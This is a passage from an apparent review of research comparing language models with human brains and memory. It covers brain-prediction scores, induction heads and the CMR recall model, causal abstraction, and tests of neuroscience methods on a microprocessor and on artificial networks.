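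### How far the functions match

A reader and a language model both take in a sequence of words and represent something about its meaning, but their tasks otherwise differ considerably. GPT2-XL receives text already split into tokens, while a listener has to find the words in a stream of sound. A transformer can use every earlier token in its context, while people soon forget the exact wording of what they hear. BERT, another model common in this research, also uses words that come later in the text, which a listener would not have heard yet.

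The review *Linguistics and human brain* notes that people learn language by interacting with others through several senses, whereas these language models learn only from text. People also usually follow a story to find out what happens, even if they predict some of its words. *Divergences between Language Models and Human Brains* identifies two main themes that models miss in the brain's responses to stories: social and emotional understanding, and common sense about physical things. Training GPT2-XL further on these themes improved its predictions of brain activity.

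The shared function is therefore at most one part of comprehension, such as working out what words mean in context. Schrimpf and colleagues propose that the shared part is prediction, a claim that is easier to test because it is more specific.

### Neighbouring sentences and simple features

Hadidi, Feghhi and colleagues (2026) reanalysed the same three datasets in *Spurious alignment between large language models and brains*. They object mainly to how the earlier study divided the data for training and testing. If people read a passage of four sentences, a shuffled split might use sentences 1, 2 and 4 to fit the prediction and sentence 3 to test it. But brain activity changes slowly, partly for reasons unrelated to the text, so the response to sentence 3 will resemble the responses to sentences 2 and 4. A model can then score well simply because it represents neighbouring sentences similarly.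 A contiguous split avoids this problem by holding out whole passages.

To measure the effect, the team built a timing model that contains no information about words. It gives neighbouring sentences in a passage similar codes and sentences in different passages unrelated codes. With shuffled splits, this model predicted brain activity about as well as GPT2-XL or better in all three datasets. With contiguous splits, it scored zero, as its design guarantees, while GPT2-XL's score fell but stayed above zero.

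The team also calculated how much of the language model's success a simpler model could account for:

$$\Omega = 1 - \frac{R^2_{\text{both}} - R^2_{\text{simple}}}{R^2_{\text{language model}}}$$

Here $R^2$ is the share of the variation in brain activity that a model explains. If the language model explains 10% alone, the simple model 8%, and the two together 11%, the language model adds only 3 percentage points to what the simple model explains. The simple model accounts for the other 7 points, or 70% of what the language model explains alone.

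Some problems remained even without the shuffled splits. The researchers next tested features such as the position of a word or sentence and the number of words. For the passages, they added static word vectors, which represent a word by the same numbers in every context. The table shows how much of GPT2-XL's success each simple model accounted for.

| Recordings | Timing model, shuffled splits | Simple text features, contiguous splits |
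|---|---|---|
| fMRI, 10 people reading short passages | Over 80% | Over 85% |
| Electrodes, 5 people reading 52 sentences | Over 50% | Over 80% |
| fMRI, 5 people listening to 8 stories | Nearly 100% | Nearly 100% |

The figures for the stories are less informative than they seem, because GPT2-XL explained almost none of the variation there and the measure becomes unstable when its denominator is near zero. The exact shares also depend on the analysis. An earlier version of the work, *What Are Large Language Models Mapping to in the Brain?* (Feghhi, Hadidi and colleagues, 2024), analysed the two passage experiments separately, and the timing model's share was 81.5% in one and 62.7% in the other.

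Position and word count also explained why untrained transformers do well. They accounted for over 98% of the untrained GPT2-XL's success in every dataset, and a model can encode both without a brain-like architecture. Feghhi and colleagues worked out how random weights can record sentence length. The function inside each unit turns inputs that average zero into outputs with a positive average, so longer sentences produce larger totals when researchers add up the tokens' numbers. The model also adds a code for each token's position, which makes sentences at the same place in different passages look alike.

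With contiguous splits, the positive correlation between how well models predicted the next word and how well they predicted brain activity also depended on including static word vectors, which do badly at both. Among models that use context, the correlation was not significant in any of the three datasets.

Even so, a simple feature such as a word's position may partly reflect language processing, because activity at many electrodes in the sentence recordings rises from word to word as the reader builds up the meaning. The datasets are also small, which makes it harder to fit a large model than a few simple features.

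A neuroscientist who reviewed the work in *Open reviews* (2025) agreed that shuffled splits were a mistake but warned against dismissing the whole field. Larger studies with proper splits, including one with fMRI recordings from 100 people, have found the link between next-word prediction and brain prediction. Hadidi and colleagues themselves describe the wider evidence as mixed but leaning positive. They reviewed 28 studies that used other recordings, and only one had shuffled its data. So the correlation may well hold for natural stories, but Antonello and Huth's explanation would still fit it.

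### One story in three languages

*Cross-lingual brain-language model alignment is robust but challenges hierarchical and computational accounts* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) used contiguous splits and a much longer text. The team analysed fMRI recordings of 49 English, 35 Mandarin and 28 French speakers who listened to *The Little Prince* for about an hour and a half. The recordings came in nine parts, and the team predicted each part after fitting on the other eight. Their main model was a 12-layer multilingual version of BERT.

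The model predicted activity in many of the same regions in all three languages, and BERT models trained on a single language gave similar maps. But the correlations were small, peaking at 0.038 when averaged over large networks of brain regions.

Yang and colleagues found that most pairs of the model's layers predicted most brain regions about equally well, although the model's representations changed steadily from layer to layer. If the layers corresponded to successive stages in the brain, early layers should have best predicted areas that process sound, and later layers should have best predicted areas that process meaning. The team found no such progression. GPT-2 and Mistral, a larger model, also showed no simple progression when the team tested them in English.

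Average scores did vary somewhat across layers, so the researchers asked whether two other quantities varied in the same way:

- Surprisal measures how unexpected a word is. If the model gives a word probability $p$, its surprisal is $-\ln p$, so a word with probability 0.25 has a surprisal of about 1.4.
- Intrinsic dimensionality is roughly the number of independent ways in which a layer's representations vary. The team estimated it by comparing the distances from each token to its nearest and second-nearest neighbours, which become almost equal when there are many dimensions. A low value suggests that the layer has compressed its information.

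Surprisal fell from layer to layer and dropped sharply at the last one, while intrinsic dimensionality peaked at layer 10. Neither followed the brain scores, which counts against the idea that a layer predicts the brain well because it is good at predicting words or compressing information. The surprisal test is rough, however, because BERT's word-prediction component was trained on the last layer and may underestimate what earlier layers could predict. BERT also predicts hidden words from the words on both sides, which is a different task from predicting the next word.

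Yang and colleagues think the scores largely reflect word meaning that the model preserves as it processes a sentence. This would explain why the layers score so similarly and why the results carry over to other languages. It also fits their finding that static word vectors from a model called FastText did as well as BERT or better. Context still contributed something. In English, BERT's last layer explained variation in 46 of 416 brain regions that its context-free input layer did not, while the reverse happened in none.

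Their explanation is plausible, but the study did not isolate word meaning. It also gave BERT only the current sentence, about 15 words on average, which limited how much context could help. The highest scores were in the primary auditory cortex, which mainly processes sound, although the models received only text. The researchers aligned each word's features with the moment the narrator spoke it, so the features also reflected the pace of speech, which may have contributed to the scores.

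Other studies suggest that the match between language models and brains depends on more than single words. *Language models and brains align due to more than next-word prediction* (2022) compared a model with a version trained further on the text that participants read. Scrambling the word order harmed both models' next-word predictions by similar amounts. After controlling for these predictions and for individual words, the researchers still found that information spanning several words contributed to the match.

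Lei, Ge and colleagues (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Think Like the Brain?*, used the same Mandarin recordings as Yang and colleagues but reached a very different conclusion. Most of the 14 models they tested predicted brain activity best from their middle layers. Models that were better at matching Chinese sentences to their English translations also predicted brain activity better, which Lei and colleagues took as evidence that better models develop brain-like hierarchies. But a peak in the middle layers doesn't show that successive layers correspond to successive brain areas. The better models could also have predicted brain activity better because they represent meaning better, which is compatible with Yang and colleagues' account.

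### Models trained to predict the brain badly

Most of these studies compare existing models, which differ in many ways at once. In *When Language Models Lose Their Mind*, Merlin and Toneva (2026) instead changed how well a model predicts brain activity and tested how this affected its command of language. They used versions of BERT, GPT-2 and Llama, and fMRI recordings of people reading a chapter of *Harry Potter* or stories from *The Moth Radio Hour*.

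They added a linear layer and trained it to predict the recordings from the model's activity. As the layer improved, training also adjusted the rest of the model to make the prediction harder. The model continued its ordinary language training on the same text so that it would not forget how to predict words.

As a control, the researchers trained other copies of each model the same way, but with the brain images shuffled. This training was equally disruptive, though nothing in the text could predict the images. They compared the two kinds of model only where prediction of the brain images had become significantly worse and language modelling had not.

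They then tested both on more than 200 datasets covering grammar, meaning, reasoning and other aspects of language. The control models significantly outperformed the misaligned ones more often than the reverse. This pattern was clear for BERT and Llama with both sets of recordings. For GPT-2, the result fell just short of significance for the *Harry Potter* recordings ($p = 0.055$) and was inconsistent for the *Moth Radio Hour* recordings, where the training had reduced the model's ability to predict brain activity by a smaller amount.

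Merlin and Toneva conclude that a model needs brain alignment to keep its linguistic competence. The control supports a weaker claim, that training a model to hide information about real brain responses does more damage than the same training with meaningless targets. It doesn't show that the damage has anything to do with the brain in particular. Brain responses to a story depend on its words, their meanings and its sentence structure, so a model trained to hide everything that predicts those responses will probably lose some of this information and do worse on language tests. The control models had no comparable information to hide.

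This worry is more than theoretical because the tests include sentence length, listed under syntax, and Feghhi and colleagues had found that sentence length predicts brain activity in some recordings. A model could do worse on the sentence-length test because it had hidden a very simple property of the text.

A stricter control would train a model to hide something else that depends on the text, such as the activity of an unrelated language model, and make it equally hard to hide. If hiding this did less damage, the brain recordings would have identified information that is especially important to language. Matching the models' language performance more broadly would also help, since Merlin and Toneva checked it only on held-out parts of the same texts.

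They also trained models to predict the brain better. These models beat the controls in every setting and the original models in most. Part of their advantage over the controls may therefore come from the random images making the controls worse. But the gains over the original models suggest that models can sometimes learn something useful from brain recordings.

### Which words matter for each prediction

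A model may contain information that predicts brain activity without using that information to predict the next word. In *Fine-grained Analysis of Brain-LLM Alignment through Input Attribution* (2026, first posted in 2025), Proietti, Capobianco and Toneva examined which words in the text matter for each kind of prediction. They used five language models and the same two sets of brain recordings as Merlin and Toneva.

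Their method estimates how much each earlier word contributes to the error of a prediction. They applied it to both the model's prediction of the next word and the linear prediction of brain activity from the model's layers. They then ranked the words for each prediction and measured the overlap between the tops of the two lists by dividing the number of words in both by the number in either. If two lists of ten words share three, for example, the overlap is 3/17, or about 0.18.

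For the words that made up the top 10% or less of the total contribution, the overlap was only about 0.1 to 0.2, still above chance. Next-word prediction relied mostly on grammatical cues and on words at the beginning and end of the context. Predicting brain activity relied more on meaning and on story elements such as characters and actions, and the important words were spread more widely over the recent text.

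Some of this spread could come from the slowness of fMRI, because each prediction combines several seconds of text. The main patterns persisted when the researchers used a shorter stretch of text, so the slowness is less likely to be the whole explanation. Proietti and colleagues interpret the difference as "a different functional readout of shared representations". Training a model to predict words gives it information about meaning and story, and the regression uses that information even when the model's guess at the next word depends on something else.

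This is further evidence that next-word prediction alone doesn't explain the scores. But the method shows only what information the regression uses, which may differ from what the brain uses. People might still predict upcoming words, either from different cues or too quickly for fMRI to track.

### Information, format or process

The evidence best supports the view that a language model and a listener's brain carry some of the same information as a story unfolds. Some of this information is as simple as the length of a sentence, but the larger studies suggest that it also includes the meanings of words and some of their context. *Neural Correlates of Language Models Are Specific to Human Language* adds that the correlations between model and brain depend on the model having learned from human language, so a complicated network alone is not enough to produce them.

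The evidence for a shared format is weaker. Because the regression is linear, it can use only information that a weighted sum of the model's activity can extract. A layer that stored the text in encrypted form could contain the same information but predict none of the brain's activity. But each layer of GPT2-XL has 1,600 numbers per token, and the regression can weight them in almost any way. As with image networks, the brain could therefore organise the same information along very different axes.

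The scores do not establish that a model and the brain share a process, because models that work very differently can get similar scores. In Yang and colleagues' study, FastText, which looks up a fixed list of numbers for each word, predicted brain activity about as well as BERT, which passes the words of a sentence through 12 layers of attention. To test for a shared process, researchers need to specify an operation and look for it in both the model and the brain, as they have begun to do by comparing attention heads with models of human memory.

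## Induction heads and human recall of lists

Researchers comparing how a language model and a brain process information need a specific operation to look for in both. One such operation is performed by induction heads, which are among the best-understood parts of language models. They continue a sequence by finding an earlier occurrence of the current word and copying what came next. People do something similar when they recall a list, and a standard psychological model of their behaviour resembles one of the circuits behind induction heads. This comparison is at Marr's algorithmic level, so the model and the brain can carry out the operation with different parts.

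### Two circuits that copy a sequence

An attention head is a component of a transformer that moves information from some tokens to others. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) defines an induction head by its behaviour when a random sequence of tokens occurs twice. At each token in the second copy, the head attends to the token that came next in the first copy and makes the model more likely to predict that token. For example, after A B … A, the head makes the model more likely to predict B.

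Take the text "light cat table water light cat". Nothing in ordinary English suggests the next word, but "table" followed "cat" before. In small models, two heads in different layers work together to predict it:

1. At every position, the first head copies in the identity of the preceding token. The position of "table" now holds the information that "cat" came just before.
2. At the second "cat", the induction head attends to the position whose preceding token was "cat". It copies the token there, "table", to the output.

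*Linking In-context Learning in Transformers to Human Episodic Memory* (Ji-An, Benna and colleagues, 2024) also describes a second circuit that makes the same prediction differently. At the second "cat", the circuit's first head attends to the earlier "cat" and copies that token's position, which is 2. The induction head then attends to position 3 and copies "table". The induction head attends to the same place in both circuits, so its attention pattern alone isn't enough to identify which circuit a model uses.

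Induction heads contribute to in-context learning, a model's ability to use earlier text to predict what comes later. Olsson and colleagues studied 34 transformers and found that induction heads form early in training, at the same time as this ability improves sharply. Removing the heads from small models greatly reduced in-context learning, but for large models the evidence was mostly correlational. *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025) reports a stronger test on synthetic sequences. Without their induction heads, models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters predicted no better than chance, and a model with 3 billion did much worse than before. Removing the same number of other heads had little effect.

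### Free recall and the drifting context

In a free recall experiment, people study a list of words one at a time and then recall as many as they can, in any order. After recalling one word, they tend to recall another that they studied close to it, more often the one after it than the one before it. Psychologists describe each step by its lag, the change in position on the studied list. If the list was "light, cat, table, water", going from "table" to "water" is a lag of +1, and going from "table" to "cat" is a lag of −1. Recall probability peaks at a lag of +1 and falls off gradually on both sides.

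The context maintenance and retrieval model, or CMR, which Sean Polyn, Kenneth Norman and Michael Kahana published in 2009, explains this with a slowly changing record of recent words called the temporal context. After word $i$ the context is

$$c_i = \rho\,c_{i-1} + \beta\,n_i$$

where $c_{i-1}$ is the context before the word, $n_i$ is what the new word contributes and $\beta$ is the weight of that contribution. The factor $\rho$ keeps the context vector at length 1, so older words gradually fade. During study, the model links each word to the context as it stood just before the word appeared.

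Suppose $\beta = 0.6$ and $\rho = 0.8$. The table shows how much of each earlier item is in the context linked to each of the four words.

| Word | Start of the experiment | "light" | "cat" | "table" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| light | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| cat | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0 | 0 |
| table | 0.64 | 0.48 | 0.6 | 0 |
| water | 0.51 | 0.38 | 0.48 | 0.6 |

Now the person recalls "table". In the model, this brings back both the context linked to "table" and the word itself. Give these equal weight, and ignore what remains of the context from earlier in the recall. The model compares this cue with the context linked to each other word by multiplying matching entries and adding up the results:

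| Candidate | From the old context | From "table" itself | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| water | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.70 |
| cat | 0.40 | 0 | 0.40 |
| light | 0.32 | 0 | 0.32 |

The old context favours the neighbours on both sides equally, because contexts change slowly. But "table" entered the context only after the person had studied it, so it favours only later words. The model turns each word's total support into a probability, which makes "water" the most likely next word and "cat" the second most likely.

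If $\beta$ is 1 and only the word itself is the cue, each word leads to the next and the model recites the list in order. The strict copying of an ideal induction head is therefore an extreme case of the memory model.

### Scoring attention heads against the memory model

Ji-An and colleagues showed that CMR can be rewritten as the second of the two induction circuits. The recalled word retrieves the context in which it occurred, much as the first head retrieves the position of an earlier "cat". The updated context then retrieves the following word, as the induction head does. The correspondence is only approximate, because CMR has to update its context one word at a time, while a standard transformer has a code for every position at once. CMR's retrieval also lacks the exponential and normalising steps of ordinary attention.

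The researchers then tested whether heads in 12 trained models behave like CMR. They gave each model 100 common words in random order, followed by the same words again. For each word in the second copy, they measured a head's attention to the matching word in the first copy and to the five words on either side of it. They averaged these scores for each lag and looked for the CMR settings that gave the most similar curve. The remaining mismatch is the CMR distance:

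$$d = \min_q \frac{1}{11}\sum_{\text{lag}=-5}^{5} \frac{(q_{\text{lag}} - a_{\text{lag}})^2}{\text{Var}(a)}$$

Here $a_{\text{lag}}$ is the head's average attention score and $q_{\text{lag}}$ is the value from CMR. A perfect fit scores 0, and Ji-An and colleagues counted heads that scored below 0.5 as CMR-like.

CMR tended to fit strong induction heads well. Across the 12 models, the 20 strongest had an average distance of 0.11. CMR-like heads were most common in the middle and later layers. They included some that researchers would not normally call induction heads, such as one that attended mainly to the earlier copy of the current word.

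A low distance doesn't show that a head resembles human memory, because CMR can also reproduce strict copying. The fitted settings are more informative. In the best-fitting heads of the Pythia models, a family of language models of different sizes, $\beta$ fell in a range similar to that found in studies of people.

The researchers also compared CMR with a bell curve that had the same number of adjustable settings. The bell curve fit far worse, with an average distance of about 1. If the variance in the formula is taken across lags, a flat line also scores 1, so the bell curve seems to have fit hardly better than a flat line. This is odd because a narrow bell centred on +1 should fit a strict induction head well. The comparison therefore probably exaggerates CMR's advantage.

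The Pythia models come with copies saved during training, so the researchers could follow the heads as they developed. The fitted values of $\beta$ rose early in training, while the models were rapidly improving at predicting the repeated list. Attention also became more concentrated on the best matches. People who are better at free recall differ from those who are worse in a similar way. Ji-An and colleagues suggest that a $\beta$ somewhat below 1 is useful when memory is unreliable, because a person who can't retrieve the next word may still reach one close to it.

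Finally, they removed the 10% of heads that were most CMR-like and tested the models on 2,000 ordinary texts. They measured in-context learning as the prediction error at the 500th token minus the error at the 50th, so a model whose error falls from 4.0 to 3.6 scores −0.4. In most models, removing these heads harmed in-context learning more than removing the same number of randomly chosen heads.

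The result shows that the heads are useful, but not that they are useful because they resemble human memory. Many of them are induction heads, so removing them should hurt the model's performance even if the graded, human-like part of their attention has no function. Ji-An and colleagues acknowledge that some other property of the heads could be responsible for the effect, and that the remaining heads may compensate when these are removed.

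### How far the recall curves match

Two later studies found a weaker resemblance. Mistry, Bajaj and colleagues (2025), in *Emergence of Episodic Memory in Transformers*, trained GPT-2-style models and examined the heads that attended most to the next word. Attention fell off gradually over the words after that, mostly within two to four tokens, but did not decline gradually over the preceding words. People tend to recall neighbouring items in both directions and over a much wider range of timescales.

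In *Temporal Dependencies in In-Context Learning*, Bajaj, Mistry and colleagues (2026) looked at the models' predictions instead of their attention. They showed eight models, with 7 to 9 billion parameters, a list of 500 words followed by a repeat of a word from the middle. They then measured the probability each model assigned to every other word coming next, averaged over 5,000 random orders. Five of the models had a clear peak at +1, but none had the human pattern of graded preference on both sides. The two Llama models' probabilities were nearly flat, and one Mistral model tended to repeat the current word. In the models with a clear peak at +1, removing 100 induction heads greatly reduced it.

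The studies may disagree partly because they measured different stages of the model's computation. Ji-An and colleagues used attention scores from before the exponential step. If the next word scores 3 points higher than the previous one, it gets $e^3$, or about 20, times as much attention. A gentle slope in the scores can therefore become a single spike in the output. Human recall curves describe what people say, so it seems fairer to compare them with a model's output.

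The tasks also reward different behaviour. In free recall, any word from the list is a correct answer. When a model reads a list for the second time, only the next word is correct, so favouring the preceding word would not help. Serial recall, in which people must repeat a list in order, would be a better match. Bajaj and colleagues gave some of the models a version of this task with lists of 14 letters. After reproducing a letter, one Llama model went on to the correct next letter with a probability of 0.98. That probability fell to 0.28 without 50 of the model's induction heads, but only to 0.90 without 50 other heads. The induction heads help the model recall in order, but the study did not test people on the same lists.

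All this work compares language models with human behaviour or a model of that behaviour, not with recorded neurons. CMR has some neural support. Mistry and colleagues cite experiments in which brain activity from the study period returned during recall, as expected if people retrieve an earlier context. But even if an attention head matched CMR perfectly, the brain might produce the same recall curves in some other way.

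### A transformer with a recurrent position code

*Relating transformers to models and neural representations of the hippocampal formation* (Whittington, Warren and Behrens, 2021) starts instead from a model of the brain, the Tolman-Eichenbaum Machine. The model describes how the hippocampus and the nearby entorhinal cortex might link places to what an animal finds there. In its task, an agent moves around a grid and predicts what it will see next. If it sees a cat, then goes north to a dog, east to a frog and south to a pig, it should predict that a step west will lead back to the cat, even if it has never taken that step.

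Whittington and colleagues made three changes to a transformer so that it could do this task:

- The position code is recurrent. The network calculates the next code from the current one with $e_{t+1} = \sigma(e_t W_a)$, where $W_a$ is a set of learned weights for the action $a$ and $\sigma$ is a simple function. A standard transformer uses the same code for, say, the tenth token of every text.
- The queries and keys come only from the position code and share the same weights. The values come only from what the agent saw. Attention therefore retrieves what the agent saw when its position code was similar.
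- Each step can attend only to earlier steps. Language models such as GPT-2 already have this restriction.

After training, the position codes contained units with grid-like and band-like tuning. On its own this would be weak evidence, since networks can develop grids for reasons that have little to do with the brain. Whittington and colleagues don't rest their case on the tuning but on a derivation. The Tolman-Eichenbaum Machine stores each experience as a vector $p$ that combines a location $g$ with an observation $x$. It later retrieves the experiences with a query $q$:

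$$q\sum_\tau p_\tau^T p_\tau = \sum_\tau (q \cdot p_\tau)\,p_\tau$$

Each stored experience contributes in proportion to its similarity to the query. If the query specifies only a location, the retrieved observation is roughly

$$\hat{x}_t = \alpha \sum_\tau (g_t \cdot g_\tau)\,x_\tau$$

with a constant $\alpha$. This is attention with locations as queries and keys and observations as values, but without the exponential and the normalisation. The derivation considers a single step of retrieval, leaves out a nonlinear function and assumes that the model gives no stored experience special weight. The two models are therefore close relatives rather than the same. Whittington and colleagues also state that they have linked transformers to neuroscience models of the hippocampus, not directly to the brain. How cells would carry out attention is still an open question.

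This result doesn't extend automatically to ordinary language models, which lack the first two changes. *The Giant Hippocampus* (2026) compares ordinary transformers with the hippocampus only as a functional analogy. The recurrent code also separates CMR from an induction circuit. Both memory models compute their current position or context from what has happened so far, while a standard transformer's position codes are supplied in advance. Ji-An and colleagues speculate that deeper transformers could build a similar context in the residual stream, but they did not test this.

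### Testing for the same algorithm

Two systems can produce identical outputs using different algorithms, as the two induction circuits do. Causal abstraction is a stricter test than comparing outputs. Researchers write down a proposed algorithm and assign each of its intermediate results to a part of the network. Then they change that part and check whether the output changes as the algorithm predicts.

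In the sequence "light cat table water light cat", the second induction circuit computes the position of the first "cat", 2, as an intermediate result. Researchers could replace this 2 with a 3 taken from a run in which the repeated word was "table". The model should then attend to position 4 and predict "water". The first circuit never computes this position, so there is nothing to replace. But it records which tokens came before "table" and "water", and swapping those two records should also make it predict "water". These interventions distinguish the circuits, although their normal behaviour is the same.

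An algorithm can also persist while the parts that carry it out change. *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale* (Tigges, Hanna and colleagues, 2024) followed Pythia models over 300 billion tokens of training. In one task, a model reads "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to" and should continue with "Mary". Some heads detect that "John" occurs twice, others use this to steer attention away from "John", and a third group copies the remaining name.

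In a model with 160 million parameters, one head began copying names after about 4 billion tokens of training and suddenly stopped at about 30 billion. Other heads took over, and the model kept performing the task. The researchers measured how much each step depended on the expected type of head, and these measures stayed fairly stable throughout. Models with up to 2.8 billion parameters used a similar algorithm. The study covered only simple tasks and one family of models.

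Causal abstraction usually requires researchers to guess the algorithm first. In *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (March 2026), Sun and Toneva proposed a way to test whether two networks share an algorithm without knowing what it is. They consider two interpretations equivalent if every network that fits one also fits the other.

The researchers make variants of each network by altering parts that don't affect the task. Then they check whether a network's internal activity is more similar to that of its own variant or to that of the other network. If the two networks share an algorithm, the variant and the other network should each be the closer match about half the time. If the variant is always closer, the algorithms probably differ. The score, called congruity, runs from 0 to 1. With 20 rounds of two comparisons each, it is 1 if a network's own variant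 is closer in 20 of the 40 comparisons, and 0 if it is closer in all 40.

Sun and Toneva first tried this on networks whose algorithms they had written. The networks decided whether a list contains each of the numbers 1 to 10 exactly once. Four of the algorithms sorted the list and two counted its elements. Networks with the same algorithm had high congruity. Pairs with different sorting algorithms averaged 0.43, and pairs in which one network sorted and the other counted averaged 0.01. On the task with John and Mary, congruity averaged 0.73 within the GPT-2 family, 0.92 within the Pythia family and 0.13 between the two, which agrees with earlier evidence that the families use different circuits.

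The method would be hard to apply to brains because researchers can't make variants of a brain by editing the parts that don't matter. They could use other people's brains as the variants, but they would first have to establish that everyone uses the same algorithm.

### What would make the comparison fail

Almost any two systems will match if they are described loosely enough. Induction heads, CMR, the hippocampus and a library catalogue all "retrieve something linked to the current item". Whether the algorithm in the Pythia models counts as stable also depends on the level of detail. The model with 160 million parameters did not use one type of head that larger models used to detect the repeated name, so their algorithms would differ under a more detailed description.

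Sun and Toneva point out that one algorithm can correspond to several circuits and one circuit to several algorithms. A successful fit therefore doesn't establish that a system uses the proposed algorithm. They define interpretations relative to a chosen level of detail, because ignoring that level leads to absurd equivalences. To make a comparison with people, researchers would need to choose the level in advance and say which results would count against a match.

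The comparison between induction heads and CMR has already done badly on one such test. With settings that fit human recall, CMR predicts a graded preference for neighbours on both sides, which Mistry's and Bajaj's teams did not find. A looser claim remains, that people and language models both use an earlier occurrence of an item to retrieve what followed it. Hu and colleagues argue that a mechanism found in a network at first provides only hypotheses about anything outside the network, which independent evidence has to test.

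At least two further tests are possible. One is to damage the memory of a single word. If a person has forgotten "table", CMR predicts that "cat" will often lead to "water" instead, while a strict induction head would still attend to the position where "table" had been. The other is to measure how long a disturbance lasts. CMR carries its context over from one recalled word to the next, so changing the context should affect several later recalls. In an induction circuit, changing the position that the first head has found should directly affect only the next prediction.

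## Testing the methods on systems whose workings are known

Neuroscientists and interpretability researchers use many of the same methods. Both measure tuning, remove parts, and summarise the activity of many parts with a few numbers. If a method tends to produce the same findings in any system, similar findings in a brain and a network may reveal little about either. Researchers can check for this by testing the methods on a system they already understand.

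### Neuroscience on a microprocessor

*Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?* (Jonas and Kording, 2017) tested neuroscience methods on the MOS 6502, a 1970s chip that powered early home computers and game consoles. Engineers know exactly how it works. It fetches an instruction from memory, decodes it and carries it out, for example by adding two stored numbers, then moves on to the next. Enthusiasts had photographed the chip under a microscope and worked out how its 3,510 transistors connect, so Jonas and Kording could simulate the state of every transistor at every moment. They treated three games, *Donkey Kong*, *Space Invaders* and *Pitfall*, as the chip's behaviours.

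They first disabled one transistor at a time and checked whether each game still drew its first picture. Disabling any of 1,565 transistors made no difference, and disabling any of 1,560 stopped all three games. Another 200 were necessary for two games, and 186 for only one. The transistors do simple jobs, such as helping to add two digits. If only one game subtracted numbers while starting up, breaking a transistor needed for subtraction would stop that game alone. A neuroscientist who found similar results in a brain might wrongly conclude that some parts specialise in a particular game, such as *Donkey Kong*.

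To measure tuning, Jonas and Kording counted each switch from off to on as a spike and compared a transistor's spike rate with the brightness of the latest pixel on the screen. A few transistors were strongly tuned to brightness, but none of the five that the researchers plotted was directly involved in setting it. The tuning probably arose because the transistors' activity and the picture both changed from one stage of the game to the next.

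They also summarised the activity of all the transistors as a mixture of six patterns, using non-negative matrix factorisation, which Schubert and colleagues had used on the weights of high-low frequency detectors. They chose six because that number gave the most interpretable results. When they compared the patterns with 25 signals whose purpose they knew, two patterns followed the chip's clock and one followed the signal that switches between reading and writing memory. The chip needs these signals, but finding them doesn't show that it works through a list of instructions.

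The results looked meaningful partly because they resembled brain data. Pairs of transistors were only weakly correlated although larger groups were clearly coordinated, as neuroscientists often find with neurons, and regions of the chip had their own rhythms. But the analyses related transistors to things the experimenters could easily observe, such as games and brightness, while the transistors actually handle instructions and binary numbers. Jonas and Kording write that they could have searched for an adder if they had known the chip contained one. *The Giant Hippocampus* likewise concludes that the study had the data but lacked a theory of which structures do which jobs.

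### Whether a chip is a fair stand-in

Neuroscientists disagreed about how far this applies to their field. In Science News' *What Donkey Kong can tell us about how to study the brain*, Terrence Sejnowski called the comparison "provocative, but misleading". Brains have spare circuits that can take over when others fail, and they change their connections as they learn. A chip can run any number of programs, whereas in the brain "the software is the hardware". Anthony Zador was more sympathetic and doubted that current methods would ever show how the brain computes. Michael Lewicki told Communications of the ACM that one group's failure with a chip was not comparable to decades of work by a whole field with specialised tools, but he agreed that data are not enough without theory.

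Jonas and Kording anticipated some of these objections. They point out that many of the differences should make the chip easier to understand than a brain. It has one type of transistor, behaves the same way every time and allows any experiment. This answers the objections about noise and complexity well, and spare circuits in brains would only make removal experiments harder to interpret. It answers Sejnowski's point about software less well, since the separation of the games from the hardware may be why the chip's tuning was uninformative.

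A network that learned to play a game has no separate program, so it avoids this problem. In *Systematic perturbation of an artificial neural network*, Fakhar and Hilgetag (2022) used an evolutionary algorithm to produce a small network that plays *Space Invaders*. It averaged 337 points, compared with 148 for random play and 1,652 for people, so it had learned something but played badly. They then removed its units and connections one at a time.

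Removing unit 0 with all 11 of its connections had little effect, but cutting only the connection from unit 0 to itself did more damage than any other single removal. That connection may have kept unit 0 from disrupting the rest of the network, which would explain why removing the whole unit had little effect.

Fakhar and Hilgetag therefore also removed units in combinations and calculated each unit's Shapley value, a measure from game theory:

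$$\phi_i = \frac{1}{|R|}\sum_{r \in R}\big[v(S_r \cup \{i\}) - v(S_r)\big]$$

Here $R$ is a set of random orderings of the units, $S_r$ contains the units that come before unit $i$ in ordering $r$, and $v(S)$ is the network's score when only the units in $S$ are intact. Suppose a network scores 100 if either of two units works and 0 if neither does. Removing either unit alone leaves the score at 100, so neither appears to matter. But whichever unit comes first in an ordering adds 100 and the other adds nothing. Each unit comes first in half of the possible orderings, so each has a Shapley value of 50.

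Unit 0 had the highest Shapley value in the network. Removing one unit at a time can therefore mislead, even in a system without separate software. Removing combinations of units is better but takes a lot of computation, since 20 units already have more than a million combinations. Fakhar and Hilgetag sampled 1,000 orderings of the units instead of trying them all. Shapley values also only rank units by importance and don't show what each unit computes.

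### One network in the place of the brain

Han, Poggio and Cheung (2023), in *System Identification of Neural Systems*, similarly tested the scores researchers use to compare networks with brains. They replaced the brain with an artificial network and checked whether the scores would identify its architecture. The six candidates were three convolutional networks, a transformer, an MLP-Mixer and the recurrent network CORnet-S. One candidate always had the same architecture as the target, usually with different random starting weights.

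These conditions were much easier than those in any experiment on a brain. The data contained no noise, the right answer was always among the candidates, and the researchers sampled 3,000 units from each target layer. They estimate that the share of neurons neuroscientists typically record would correspond to only 1 to 200 units per layer.

With linear prediction, the right architecture scored highest for most layers. But for several layers of VGG11, ResNet18 and CORnet-S, a different architecture scored highest. CORnet-S, which has recurrent connections, was the best match for some layers of ResNet18, which has none, so a researcher who trusted the score would have wrongly concluded that ResNet18 was recurrent. This matters because researchers have used such scores to argue that recurrent connections are important in the monkey visual system.

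Han and colleagues also tested centered kernel alignment (CKA), which is closely related to representational similarity analysis. CKA ranked the right architecture first for every target they tried, although some wrong ones scored nearly as high. The margin grew when they used all of the target's units instead of a sample.

The choice of images mattered too. To measure how clearly a score picked out the right architecture, the researchers calculated

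$$\text{identifiability} = \frac{s_{\text{right}} - \bar{s}_{\text{wrong}}}{s_{\text{right}} + \bar{s}_{\text{wrong}}}$$

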